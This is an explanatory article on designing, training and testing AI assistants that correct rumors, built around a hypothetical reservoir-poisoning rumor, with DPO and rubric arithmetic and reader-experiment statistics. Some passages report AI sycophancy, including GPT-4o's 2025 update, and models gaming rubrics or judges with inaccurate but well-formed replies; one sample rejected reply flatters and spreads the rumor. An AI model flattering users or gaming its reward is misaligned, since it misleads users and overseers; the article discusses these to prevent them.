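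The objection is therefore correct about what models can do, but it is not a reason for assistants to stop correcting rumors, because stopping would not make the people who use models to mislead any less capable. Arguments against a theory also cut the share of participants who said they would publicly post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points, whereas arguments in favor raised that share much less or not at all.

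The accuracy instruction did not completely remove the problem, because a model can mislead with true statements. One example is "The town drained the reservoir without warning, won't say why and is withholding the test results until Thursday." If the laboratory needs until Thursday to finish, each part could pass a lenient fact-check, but the sentence makes an ordinary delay sound like a cover-up. An assistant could accidentally write something similar on the first day of a rumor, when it has only suggestive facts.

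### The reservoir on day one and day five

For the Trump and Kirk dialogues, Costello and colleagues sorted what the model should know into confirmed facts, claims investigators or journalists had debunked, and open questions. An assistant can sort what it finds about the reservoir the same way. Suppose the town drains it on a Monday, and a photo of dead fish starts to circulate with the rumor.

| | Day one (Monday) | Day five (Friday) |
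|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The town drained the reservoir and is testing the water | The town replaced a valve, and the water passed its tests |
| Debunked | The photo shows a different lake | The photo shows a different lake, and nobody poisoned the water |
| Open | Why the town drained the reservoir, and whether the water is safe | Why residents got no notice |

On Monday, the assistant could answer the resident like this:

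> Nobody has confirmed or ruled out yet that the water was poisoned. The town drained the reservoir on Monday morning and hasn't said why. The photo of dead fish shows a different lake. The town is testing the water, which takes three days, so I'd follow its advice on drinking water until the results come out on Thursday.

The assistant is right to say "not confirmed" because nobody knows more than that yet. It can still be definite about the photo, and correcting that removes one reason to believe the rumor without implying that the rest is settled. Saying how long the tests take keeps the delay from looking suspicious.

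A firmer denial would probably reduce belief in the rumor more, but if somebody had poisoned the water, it would mislead every resident who asked, just when they were deciding whether to drink it. Naming the days also helps avoid misleading people. If someone copies the reply into a group chat, a person who reads it there on Saturday can see that it is out of date.

No experiment has tested replies this early. The Trump study began three days after the shooting, so the evidence fits the Friday reply better:

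> No, nobody poisoned the water. The town drained the reservoir to replace a valve, and the water passed its tests on Thursday. When you asked on Monday, the town hadn't given a reason and the results weren't in.

The final sentence explains why the answer has changed. Without it, a resident who already suspects a cover-up might think someone told the assistant to change its story. This is a guess about how people would react, but the sentence is true and has little downside. A resident who asks for the first time on Friday doesn't need it.

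## Training an assistant to correct well

An assistant has to correct rumors that nobody planned for, so a developer can't write the reply to each resident by hand. Instead, the developer has to write down what a good correction looks like, collect examples, and train the model to produce similar replies. A mistake at any step can leave the assistant giving replies that only look like good corrections.

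### Writing the rule

A rule is useful for training if two people who read the same reply would usually agree on whether it follows the rule. "Correct misinformation clearly and kindly" fails that test. The evidence on memory and belief supports something closer to this:

When a user asserts a false claim or asks whether it is true, the assistant should say plainly in the first two sentences that it is false. It should state the claim only once, together with the verdict, and give the true account, if anyone knows it, and a reason the user could check. If the evidence doesn't settle the claim, the assistant should say what is confirmed and what is still open. If the claim is true, it should say so. If the user hasn't raised a claim, the assistant should mention it only if it distorts what they asked about and is either widespread or harmful.

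The plain verdict and the true account have the best support, because researchers have measured how both affect belief. The two-sentence limit is a judgment call, based on how easily readers miss a line in a long reply. The rule doesn't specify whether the fact or the myth comes first, because the order made little difference.

The word "asserts" limits corrections to claims the user presents as true. A novelist who wants a scene in which someone poisons a reservoir has made no such claim, so the assistant shouldn't add a correction about how reservoirs work.

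Putting the verdict first may also make a correction less accurate. A model writes its reply from beginning to end, so if it opens with "false" before working out the answer, it may go on to defend a mistake. OpenAI dealt with a similar problem in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, by advising earlier models to show their work before answering hard problems that required calculation (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI, 2026). Newer models learn to do this in training. A model that reasons before it replies can check the rumor first and still put the verdict at the top.

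### What OpenAI and Anthropic already ask for

OpenAI sorts the Spec's default behaviors by how easily users can change them. It wrote in March 2026 that tone and style can shift with the context, but that truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes" and change only when someone explicitly asks. By this division, a correction's verdict on the rumor and its true account fall under truthfulness, and the phrasing around them is style.

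On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which means the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This value fits the draft rule's points on verdicts and open questions.

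Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. A developer who wants the verdict at the top of the reply will therefore probably have to write that rule separately. Deciding what counts as style also becomes more important, because a model that treats hedging as a matter of taste will give weaker denials to users who like soft replies.

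The new Spec is also relevant when a resident wants help with an angry letter about the poisoning. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI tells the model to consider how users might respond to relevant information, not only what they seem to want immediately. Its example is someone who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the point but should leave the decision to the user.

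Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. A good character might help a model with cases that no rule covers, but it is harder to check a reply for virtue than to check whether its first two sentences contain a verdict. Even a developer who prefers Anthropic's approach would need something like the draft rule to find out whether that approach had worked.

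### Building the examples

The training prompts should vary in whether the claim is true and in how the user raises it. Each prompt should also come with the evidence available at the time, since the right reply depends on it.

| What the evidence shows | The user asks outright | The user buries the claim in a request |
|---|---|---|
| False (Friday) | "Did someone poison the reservoir?" | "Write a post warning my neighbors about the poisoned reservoir." |
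| True (Friday) | "Did the town drain the reservoir to replace a valve?" | "Write a complaint that the town gave residents no notice." |
| Unsettled (Monday) | "Did someone poison the reservoir?" | "Write a post warning my neighbors about the poisoned reservoir." |

The prompts about poison are identical on Monday and Friday. A model can't get both right by learning that poisoning stories are usually false, so it has to use the evidence.

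Test designers can produce such prompts in bulk. For *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, they collected Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and checked them by hand. A model rewrote each misconception as a statement of fact. The designers then put the statements into templates with different levels of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them.

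*Cancer-Myth* (2025) shows how hard it can be for models to correct a false claim that a question takes for granted. The researchers started with 994 common myths about cancer and had a model write patients' questions that assumed a myth was true and included complicated personal details. After physicians reviewed the questions, 585 remained. MDAgents, a medical system in which several models play doctors and pool their answers, corrected only 2.2 percent of the false assumptions. The researchers designed the questions to be difficult, so ordinary patients would probably fare better. Still, a training set of only "is this true?" questions would leave out the cases where models most need practice.

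Including too few true claims would also be a mistake. Three-quarters of the exam statements in *Pushback in a Haystack* were false, so a model that called everything false would usually have been right. This ratio suits a study of how models dispute falsehoods, but a model trained on it could learn to deny whatever it reads. Roughly equal numbers of true and false claims would be a better start, since about half of the posts on which Grok gave X users a plain verdict were true.

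Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new Spec's examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't help a model in difficult cases. A harder example would be a resident who writes that the town drained the reservoir without notice because of the poison. The town gave no notice, so the reply has to confirm that and deny that there was poison.

For each prompt, the developer needs at least one good reply and one bad one. Suppose the resident asks on Friday for the post warning the neighbors. The preferred reply might begin:

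> The town drained the reservoir to replace a valve, and the water passed its tests on Thursday. Nobody poisoned it. Here's a post that tells your neighbors what happened.

The rejected reply might be:

> It's great that you're looking out for your neighbors! Here's a draft: "Someone has poisoned the reservoir. Don't drink the tap water." You may want to add that some people have questioned this.

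The bad reply flatters the user, gives a false warning, hedges late and doesn't mention the valve. A model trained only on pairs like this might learn only to drop the flattery. The developer should therefore add rejected replies that match the good one except for a single flaw, such as a denial weakened to "may not have been poisoned" or moved below the post.

OpenAI uses similar pairs in the Spec. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply provides the plan, and the bad one opens with ethical questions the user must address first. A developer teaching corrections should keep that example in mind, because the resident still wants a post for the neighbors, which a lecture about misinformation wouldn't provide.

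### Training on pairs of replies

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a common way to train on such pairs. It adjusts the model so that the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. For each pair, training tries to make this number, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one.
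- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write reply y to that prompt.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before training.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. A larger β keeps it closer.

Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so the expression in square brackets is zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the plain denial 8 times as likely as before and the hedged reply a quarter as likely as before. The expression in brackets is then log 8 − log 0.25 = log 32, or about 3.47. With β = 0.1, σ is 0.59 and the loss falls to 0.53.

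The loss depends only on how the likelihood of one reply changes relative to the other. It would also be 0.53 if the plain denial became half as likely and the hedged one 64 times less likely. The model would then have learned to avoid the hedge without learning to write the denial, and the lost probability would have gone to replies that nobody had rated. Developers should therefore read the trained model's replies rather than rely on a falling loss.

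DPO can also magnify a mild preference among the people who choose between replies. Suppose 60 percent of them like "The poisoning story may not be accurate" better than "Nobody poisoned the water", perhaps because it sounds more polite. If training fits their choices perfectly, the odds of the hedge against the plain denial rise by a factor of

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β).

That is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, with β = 0.1, but only 2.25 with β = 0.5. Real training rarely fits choices so exactly, but a slight preference for soft wording could still become a strong tendency in the model.

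In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that OpenAI later said this kind of change had made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged such behavior, so a good written rule does not help much if training rewards something else.

One precaution is to give raters the evidence and have them decide which replies are accurate before they consider which one they like. If both are accurate, raters can then choose between them on tone.

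### Training a model to leave something out

If stating the rumor were the main danger, a developer could train the model to avoid stating it. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. They trained a model to follow instructions that name one thing it must not discuss (the pink elephant) and another it should discuss instead (the grey elephant). The pink elephant refers to the difficulty of not thinking about one when told not to.

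Castricato and colleagues built on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and revises replies according to written principles. They skipped the usual step of ranking replies and used DPO directly on the critiques and revisions, which makes the data cheaper to produce. Their model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, did significantly better than the standard chat version and a prompted baseline. On their test set, it did as well as GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available.

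The result is from 2024, and today's models are far better at following instructions, so a developer might not need special training for this now. But the result does show that a fairly small model can learn to avoid a subject named in its own instructions.

Avoiding a topic is the wrong skill for correcting most rumors. If a model were trained to avoid mentioning the poisoning and discuss the valve instead, a reply that mentioned only the valve would count as a complete success, even though it wouldn't answer a resident who asked about poison. The model could even learn to change the subject, for instance by describing the reservoir's history.

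The method could be more useful for the draft rule's sixth point. A developer could take replies that bring up the rumor unprompted, have a model remove the rumor, and use the shortened replies as the preferred ones. The training set would also need prompts in which the user raises the rumor and the preferred reply denies it. Otherwise the model might learn never to mention poison.

### Training against a written rubric

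Instead of comparing two finished replies, a developer can have the model write several replies to a prompt and score each against a rubric, a list of what a good reply must contain. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which usually aims to maximize

average score − β × KL(π, π₀),

where KL measures how far the model's replies have drifted from those of the frozen copy. The penalty discourages the model from chasing points with text that no longer resembles normal writing. DPO comes from the same trade-off, but it uses pairs instead of scores.

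*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a rubric system that OpenAI uses for testing, though a developer could borrow its design for training. The system has 596 short conversations, each with a brief rubric that covers only the point at issue. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It scores each reply five times, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent, but these figures cover the whole Spec and don't measure how well either model corrects rumors.

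A pass mark suits a test better than it suits training. If every reply to a prompt fails, the model gets no information about which failure came closest. A rubric for training can award points for each part. For the resident's question on Friday, it might look like this:

| Requirement | Points |
|---|---|
| Plainly denies that anyone poisoned the water | 3 |
| Does so in the first two sentences | 2 |
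| Gives the true account | 2 |
| Gives a reason the resident could check | 2 |
| States the rumor no more than once | 1 |

The developer also needs to require that replies be accurate. *Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques* (2025) defines accuracy strictly for written replies to misinformation. The evidence must support every statement in the reply, and the reply must make clear that every false statement in the original claim is false. If the resident writes that the council poisoned the water and faked the tests, a reply that denies only the poisoning isn't enough. The two requirements can conflict, because the evidence may not cover the accusation about the tests. The reply should then leave that accusation open, since inventing a rebuttal would be worse than giving an incomplete one.

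Suppose the model writes four replies. The table shows their scores from two judges. The first checks only whether a reply has the parts of a correction. The second does the same but gives zero to any reply with a false statement.

| Reply | Form only | With the accuracy check |
|---|---|---|
| "The poisoning story is false. The town drained the reservoir to replace a valve, and the water passed its tests." | 10 | 10 |
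| "The poisoning story is false. The town drained the reservoir to clear algae, and the water passed its tests." | 10 | 0 |
| "The town drained the reservoir to replace a valve, and the water passed its tests." | 5 | 5 |
| "Your concern makes sense, but the poisoning story may not be accurate. The town was replacing a valve." | 3 | 3 |

Many training methods compare each reply's score with the group average. With the judge of form, the average is 7, so training encourages the reply that invents the algae as much as the reply about the valve. With the accuracy check, the average is 4.5, and the algae reply scores well below it.

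The reply that never mentions the rumor now scores half a point above average, so training would slightly encourage it as well. A developer can prevent this by capping any reply without a verdict at 3 points. The average then falls to 4, and the same reply is a point below it.

It is realistic to worry that a judge will reward form, because the truth about a myth is usually phrased as a denial. A judge can often pick the accurate answer just by choosing the one that begins with "No". *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a way to remove such clues from tests of truthfulness. A model writes false answers that open with a denial but still assert the myth. The model's instructions include an example of a common mistake, which is to offer "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" as a false answer when it is true.

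The developer could also test the judge the same way with the reservoir example. The reply "No, the valve story is a myth. Tests found poison in the water" has a verdict, an account and a reason, but all three are wrong. If the judge gives it a high score, the developer needs to fix the judge before training begins.

The rubric also has to change with the evidence. On Monday, "nobody poisoned the water" should earn nothing, and the first 3 points should go to a reply that says the question is still open. If a claim is true, those points should go to a reply that confirms it. Using the Friday rubric for every prompt would reward the model for denying claims regardless of the evidence.

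### Making the model stop and check

Training may not be necessary to fix a model that fails to dispute a claim it can identify as false. In 2026, Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky proposed a simple fix: put "Wait a minute" at the beginning of the model's output and let it continue from there. People use the phrase before an objection, so a model that continues the text is more likely to produce one.

*Pushback in a Haystack* tested this on 500 of the students' and professors' requests per model and language, using both the English phrase and translations into Chinese, German, Hindi and Yoruba. Both could increase pushback. In English, some models disputed false statements as often as when the user asked directly whether the statement was true. The phrase also reduced praise and hedging, though it didn't always remove them.

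The researchers had noticed that the word "wait" was common in the private reasoning of the models that pushed back most reliably. It appeared in over 95 percent of the reasoning texts from the two Qwen 3.5 models, compared with 17.6 percent for Mistral Small 4, 5.9 percent for Gemma 4 E4B and 2.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With so few models, this is only suggestive, since Qwen's developers may have done many other things differently.

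In some cases, models corrected more false claims but also disputed more true ones. How much this matters depends on how often users are wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a phrase leads a model to dispute an additional 20 percent of false claims and 5 percent of true ones. If half of 100 claims are false, the model corrects 10 more false claims and wrongly disputes 2 or 3 more true ones. If only 10 are false, it corrects 2 more and wrongly disputes 4 or 5 more true ones. A phrase that helps on a test with many false claims could therefore do harm in ordinary use if users are usually right.

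A developer could limit the damage by using the phrase only to produce training examples. The model would answer each prompt with the phrase, someone would check the replies against the evidence, and the accurate ones would become preferred replies with the phrase removed. This would let the developer discard the mistaken objections before any user saw them, though *Pushback in a Haystack* did not test it.

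### Rewarding changed beliefs

DPO and rubrics both reward text that somebody expects to work. Rewarding replies according to what readers believe afterward, preferably a week or more later, would be more direct.

Labeling each pair of replies by testing readers' beliefs would be expensive. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between two replies, a researcher needs about 400 readers for each reply, so a modest training set of 1,000 pairs would require about 800,000 readings. Experiments on belief are therefore better suited to choosing the rule than to labeling each pair. A developer could train another model to predict readers' beliefs from existing experiments, but the assistant might then learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

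Rewarding a model for changing minds could also make it good at moving people either toward or away from the truth, as GPT-4o was with conspiracy theories. The reward should therefore depend on whether readers' beliefs end up closer to what the evidence supports. On Friday, a reply would earn points for lowering belief in the poisoning, but it should lose some of those points if it also made people doubt that the town had replaced a valve.

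## Testing whether a correction style works

A model trained on the draft rule may not follow it, and readers may not believe its corrections even when it does. An audit of the model's replies shows whether it follows the rule, and an experiment on readers shows whether following the rule changes what people believe. Researchers can repeat the audit after every round of training, but the experiment takes weeks and requires paying readers, so it makes sense to fix any problems the audit finds first.

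### Auditing the replies

For an audit, the developer gives the model prompts that were not in its training set and counts features of its replies:

| Feature | What to record |
|---|---|
| Plain verdict | Whether the reply says outright that the claim is false |
| Position | Which sentence contains the verdict |
| Statements of the claim | How often the reply states the rumor, including to deny it |
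| True account | Whether the reply says what really happened, and whether the evidence supports it |
| Affirmation | Whether the reply also praises or confirms the false claim |
| Wrong disputes | How often the model disputes a claim that is true |

A test needs a large, separate set of prompts built on true claims to measure how often the model wrongly disputes them. If a model disputes none of 100 true claims, its real error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, because with no errors in n tries, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 true claims with no errors.

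Each feature must also be one that two people would count the same way. *Pushback in a Haystack* started with seven categories and ended with four, partly because annotators kept disagreeing about the boundaries of the finer ones. Counting statements of the rumor should be easier than it was with technical exam material, since anyone can see whether a reply mentions poison. The developer still needs a rule for borderline cases, and a sensible one is to count a sentence only if a newcomer could learn the rumor from it. Under that rule, "the story you heard is false" would not count.

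### Checking an automated judge

Few developers will read thousands of replies by hand, so another model usually does the labeling. To find out whether it can be trusted, people label a sample of the same replies and the developer compares the two sets of labels. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which the labelers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label the same number of times.

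Suppose a person and the judge each find a plain verdict in 90 of 100 replies. They agree that 82 replies have one and that 2 do not, so their agreement is 84 percent. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, so kappa is only 0.11. The judge found just 2 of the 10 replies that the person marked as lacking a verdict, and those are the ones the developer most needs to find. If the person and the judge had each found a verdict in half of the replies, the same 84 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

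The sample should contain plenty of failures. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, most lines of a reply contained no pushback or affirmation, so the researchers had a model search for likely lines before people labeled them. This saves time, but people are less likely to see phrases the search misses.

The people should also work independently. For the four languages other than English, annotators started with the lead annotator's labels on a translation and changed the ones they disagreed with. Agreement between annotators was 0.87 in Hindi, 0.89 in Yoruba and 0.82 in English. The shared starting point may explain part of the difference.

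A judge with a good overall kappa can still be less reliable on one style of correction. In German, the judge's agreement with the two annotators was 0.77 and 0.81 for explicit refutation, but only 0.55 and 0.61 for indirect pushback. Such a gap can distort a comparison of styles. Suppose two models each give a verdict in 90 percent of their replies, but one writes "the story is false" and the other writes "nobody poisoned the water". If the judge recognizes 95 percent of the first model's verdicts and only 80 percent of the second's, the measured rates would be about 86 percent and 72 percent. The developer should therefore check the judge separately on each style.

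### The groups a reader experiment needs

The four groups in Ecker and colleagues' experiments on obscure claims are a good model. With two correction styles, A and B, there are six: people who never meet the rumor, people who get only the rumor, people who get the rumor and then A or B, and people who get only A or only B. Each question needs its own comparison:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
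| Does A help people who have heard the rumor? | Rumor then A, against rumor only |
| Does the rumor still influence people after A? | Rumor then A, against never exposed |
| Does A cause a familiarity backfire in newcomers? | A only, against never exposed |
| Does A work better than B? | Rumor then A, against rumor then B |

An experiment needs a group that never sees the rumor to detect whether a correction backfires by making the rumor familiar to people who hadn't heard it. The experiment in *Pushback in a Haystack* had no such group. As in the vaccination trial, finding that correction style A does better than the rumor alone, while style B doesn't, would not show that A is better than B.

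The never-exposed group should go through the same steps as the others. In Ecker and colleagues' experiments, it took only the final test, while the delayed groups had to return after a week, and some people didn't. People who return may be more careful than those who don't, so the groups could differ for reasons unrelated to the corrections. Giving the never-exposed group an unrelated text in the first session would solve this.

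A rumor-only group leaves people misinformed, at least until the researchers explain the study at the end. For this reason, Swire-Thompson and colleagues had no uncorrected group in the first two of their 2021 comparisons of formats. A rumor about an invented town is safer, because nobody can act on it. It also guarantees that the never-exposed group hasn't heard the rumor elsewhere. But people have no settled opinions about a town that doesn't exist, so their answers will be less consistent.

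### What to measure, and when

The test should come at least a week after the correction. An immediate test mostly measures whether people remember what they just read. In Ecker and colleagues' second experiment, the benefit of a bare denial to newcomers had disappeared after a week. The rumor's effect can also take time to appear. In the same experiment, seeing a false claim without a correction reliably raised scores on the inference questions after a week, but not immediately. A familiarity backfire should likewise appear only once people have begun to forget the denial, so an immediate test would be too early to detect it.

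Studies lose participants when they wait to test them again. About 80 percent returned after a week in Ecker and colleagues' first experiment, and 84 percent in the second. *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, a study of rumors around the 2024 Olympics, lost a much larger share. It recruited 1,500 people for two surveys three weeks apart, and had 606 left for its analysis of backfires after removing those who missed a survey or failed an attention check.

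Inference questions should come before belief ratings in the test. An inference question such as "Should the town offer residents blood tests?" shows whether people reason as if the rumor were true, without stating the rumor. A belief rating has to state it, which reminds corrected readers of the correction and introduces the rumor to the group that was never exposed to it.

Asking for a rating before the correction makes the experiment more precise, but it has the same problem because it also exposes people to the rumor. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022), people rated false claims twice, three weeks apart, with no correction. Their belief rose by d = 0.22 in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. An earlier rating is therefore fine for people who already know the rumor, but not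 for people who haven't heard it.

Two further measures help detect side effects. Measuring belief in related true claims shows whether a style makes people doubt everything about the topic, as corrections that covered only myths seemed to do in the 2021 comparisons. Measuring trust in the assistant shows whether a style puts people off asking again, but trust should not be the main measure because people can trust an assistant that misleads them.

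Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Swire-Thompson and colleagues mention a 2010 experiment in which nearly everyone worked out that it was about updating memory. Giving participants another task, such as choosing search terms, makes the purpose less obvious and their attention more realistic. Asking at the end whether the reply said anything about the rumor would separate people who missed the correction from those who read it and were not convinced.

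### How an unreliable question produces a backfire

If someone rates the poisoning rumor twice, the two ratings will probably differ a little even if nothing has changed their mind. A question is reliable if people's two ratings mostly agree. Researchers measure this with the correlation r between the first and second ratings, which is 1 if the second ratings can be predicted perfectly from the first and 0 if they are unrelated.

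With an unreliable question, extreme ratings are partly accidents, and people who gave one tend to give a more ordinary answer the next time. This is called regression to the mean. If the average m and the spread of the ratings stay the same, the expected second rating is

m + r × (first rating − m).

Suppose the average is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a correction lowers everyone's belief by exactly 1 point.

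| Reliability (r) | First rating | Second rating, no correction | Second rating, corrected | Apparent effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.4 | +1.4 |
| 0.40 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.6 | −3.4 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.85 | 9 | 8.4 | 7.4 | −1.6 |

The correction worked equally well on everyone, but with the unreliable question, people who initially doubted the rumor seem to believe it more afterward. A researcher who looked only at these doubters would report a backfire. That would be a mistake, because belief also rose by 2.4 points among doubters in the group that saw no correction. Swire-Thompson and colleagues made the same point in their 2020 review, using simulated ratings with these two reliabilities. They also noted that researchers had found worldview backfires almost entirely in subgroups.

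The review covered 72 measures of belief, intention or reasoning, half of which used a single question. Researchers reported a backfire on 37 percent of the single-question measures, but only 8 percent of those with several questions.

The 2022 experiments tested the link to reliability directly. 920 people rated 21 false claims, and about half of them read corrections. Three weeks later, everyone rated the claims again. Swire-Thompson and colleagues counted how often a rating had risen by at least 2 points on an 11-point scale. In the first experiment, this happened in 12.7 percent of cases after a correction and 24.0 percent without one. No claim's ratings rose more often with a correction than without one. Apparent backfires, meaning rises after a correction, were most common for the claims with the least reliable ratings. The correlations between reliability and backfire rate were −0.61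 and −0.73.

One correction appeared to backfire. In the second experiment, people who had read a correction of the claim that Marmite, a British spread, is mostly meat believed the claim more strongly three weeks later than people rating it for the first time. The difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of claims they had tested. Without that adjustment, testing 21 claims in each of two experiments should produce about two significant differences by chance, one of them in the direction of a backfire.

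The correlations don't rule out familiarity as a cause. Less familiar claims had more apparent backfires, as the familiarity account predicts, but their ratings were also less reliable, perhaps because people have no firm view about subjects like Marmite. 21 claims are too few to separate the two explanations. The comparison with the uncorrected group is better evidence because it doesn't depend on why ratings fluctuate.

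Asking several questions and averaging the answers makes a measure more reliable. If the questions measure the same belief and their errors are unrelated, the average of k questions has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Four questions with a reliability of 0.40 each have a combined reliability of 0.73, just above the 0.70 that the 2020 review recommends as a minimum for a single question. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, the researchers replaced the original study's single questions with sets of several. They also added a bare list of labeled myths, which they expected to be especially likely to backfire, and still found no familiarity backfire.

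### How many readers an experiment needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 5 percent significance level, it is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or about 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting d = 0.38 takes 109 people per group, while detecting d = 0.10 takes 1,568. These counts include only people who finish the study, so the developer has to recruit more.

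Unreliable questions raise the number of people needed further, because random variation in the answers makes the same difference look smaller. Detecting d = 0.30 would take 175 people per group with a perfectly reliable measure, 240 with a reliability of 0.73, and 436 with a reliability of 0.40.

Small experiments often miss small effects and exaggerate the ones they find. Suppose one style is better than another by d = 0.10, and an experiment has 100 people in each group. The experiment has about an 11 percent chance of finding a significant difference, and the observed difference must be at least 0.28 to be significant. Any significant result would therefore be at least 2.8 times the true difference, or in the wrong direction.

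Having too few participants may explain the backfire in Ecker and colleagues' first experiment, which they could not reproduce. They had calculated that they needed 352 people in two groups, or 176 per group, to detect an effect of d = 0.30. Because of a miscommunication, they recruited 440 for all four groups, or about 110 per group, and analyzed data from 371.

A study of correction formats with about 100 people per group can rule out a very large difference between formats, but it can't show that two formats are equally good. With 109 people per group, the 95 percent interval around a difference extends about 0.27 standard deviations each way, so even if the observed difference is zero, either format could still be usefully better. With 1,568 per group, the interval extends only 0.07 each way, so an observed difference of zero would be enough to treat the formats as practically the same.

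Differences that small can still matter for an assistant. Suppose a million people ask about a rumor, and 30 percent of them would still believe it after reading the worse of two corrections. If belief follows a bell curve, a correction that is better by d = 0.10 would lower that share to 26.6 percent, so 34,000 fewer people would believe the rumor. If both styles cost the same to train and neither has a side effect, the developer may as well use the one with the better estimate, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. If the better-looking style makes replies longer or less accurate, the developer should have stronger evidence before choosing it.

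### Simulated readers

Developers can use language models in place of human readers for much less money. The developer gives the model a description of a person, the rumor and the correction, and asks how that person would rate the claim.

In the most encouraging result, a 2024 study of 70 preregistered survey experiments, GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the real ones at about 0.85 to 0.94, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). But correlation doesn't measure whether predicted effects are the right size, so a model could predict double every real effect and still have a correlation of 1. A model may also distinguish strong treatments from useless ones but be unable to rank two correction styles whose effects differ by d = 0.10.

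Models vary most in the size of the effect they show. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave three models the same task as 522 people, who had rated the accuracy of political headlines with or without an AI credibility label. All three models shifted their ratings in the same direction as people did. The labels accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation in people's ratings and 0.2 percent in GPT-5.2's, but 16.8 percent in a small Llama model's. A developer who had tested the labels only on the Llama model would have greatly overestimated their effect on people.

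Hoq and Weninger also describe a large 2025 replication in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects in published experiments, but often produced significant effects where the original researchers had found none. This is a serious weakness when comparing two decent correction styles, because the true difference between them is probably close to zero.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had six models simulate each of 391 British participants, who had rated their opinions on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. When the models were given a person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias, though they still made sizable errors about individuals. The simulated opinions changed more often than the real ones, but by less, and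 most of the models chose the neutral answer too often. Without the real starting opinions, all six failed. If a developer has to survey real people first, much of the saving from using simulated ones disappears.

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, 2026) found only a modest correlation between simulated and real survey answers about misinformation. The simulated answers depended too heavily on people's attitudes and mostly ignored whom they knew, which is a serious omission when a rumor spreads between neighbors. Simulated answers can also look realistic without changing after a correction the way people's answers would (*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, 2026).

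The delayed test is probably the hardest part to simulate. Telling a model that a week has passed doesn't make it forget anything, so it has to predict what a person would forget. Adding more simulated readers wouldn't correct any bias in that prediction, even though with 5,000 in each group the 95 percent interval would extend only 0.04 standard deviations each way. Simulated readers are better suited to a pilot, where they can reveal a confusing question or an ambiguous draft before the developer pays people to take part.

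### A test of two reservoir replies

Suppose a developer wants to know whether stating the poisoning rumor makes a correction better or worse. The plain denial is:

> Nobody poisoned the water. The town drained the reservoir to replace a valve, and the water passed its tests.

The fact-only reply leaves out the first sentence.

The developer trains one version of the model in each style, then audits both on the same 200 false claims and 200 true ones. The results here and below are invented.

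| Feature | Plain denial | Fact-only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict in the first two sentences | 94% | 3% |
| Average number of times the reply states the rumor | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| True account given | 97% | 98% |
| Praise or confirmation of the false claim | 4% | 5% |
| True claims wrongly disputed | 2% | 1% |

As intended, the two versions differ almost only in the verdict and the statement of the rumor. The figures for wrong disputes come from four mistakes in one version and two in the other, which are too few to show that the plain denial makes a model less accurate.

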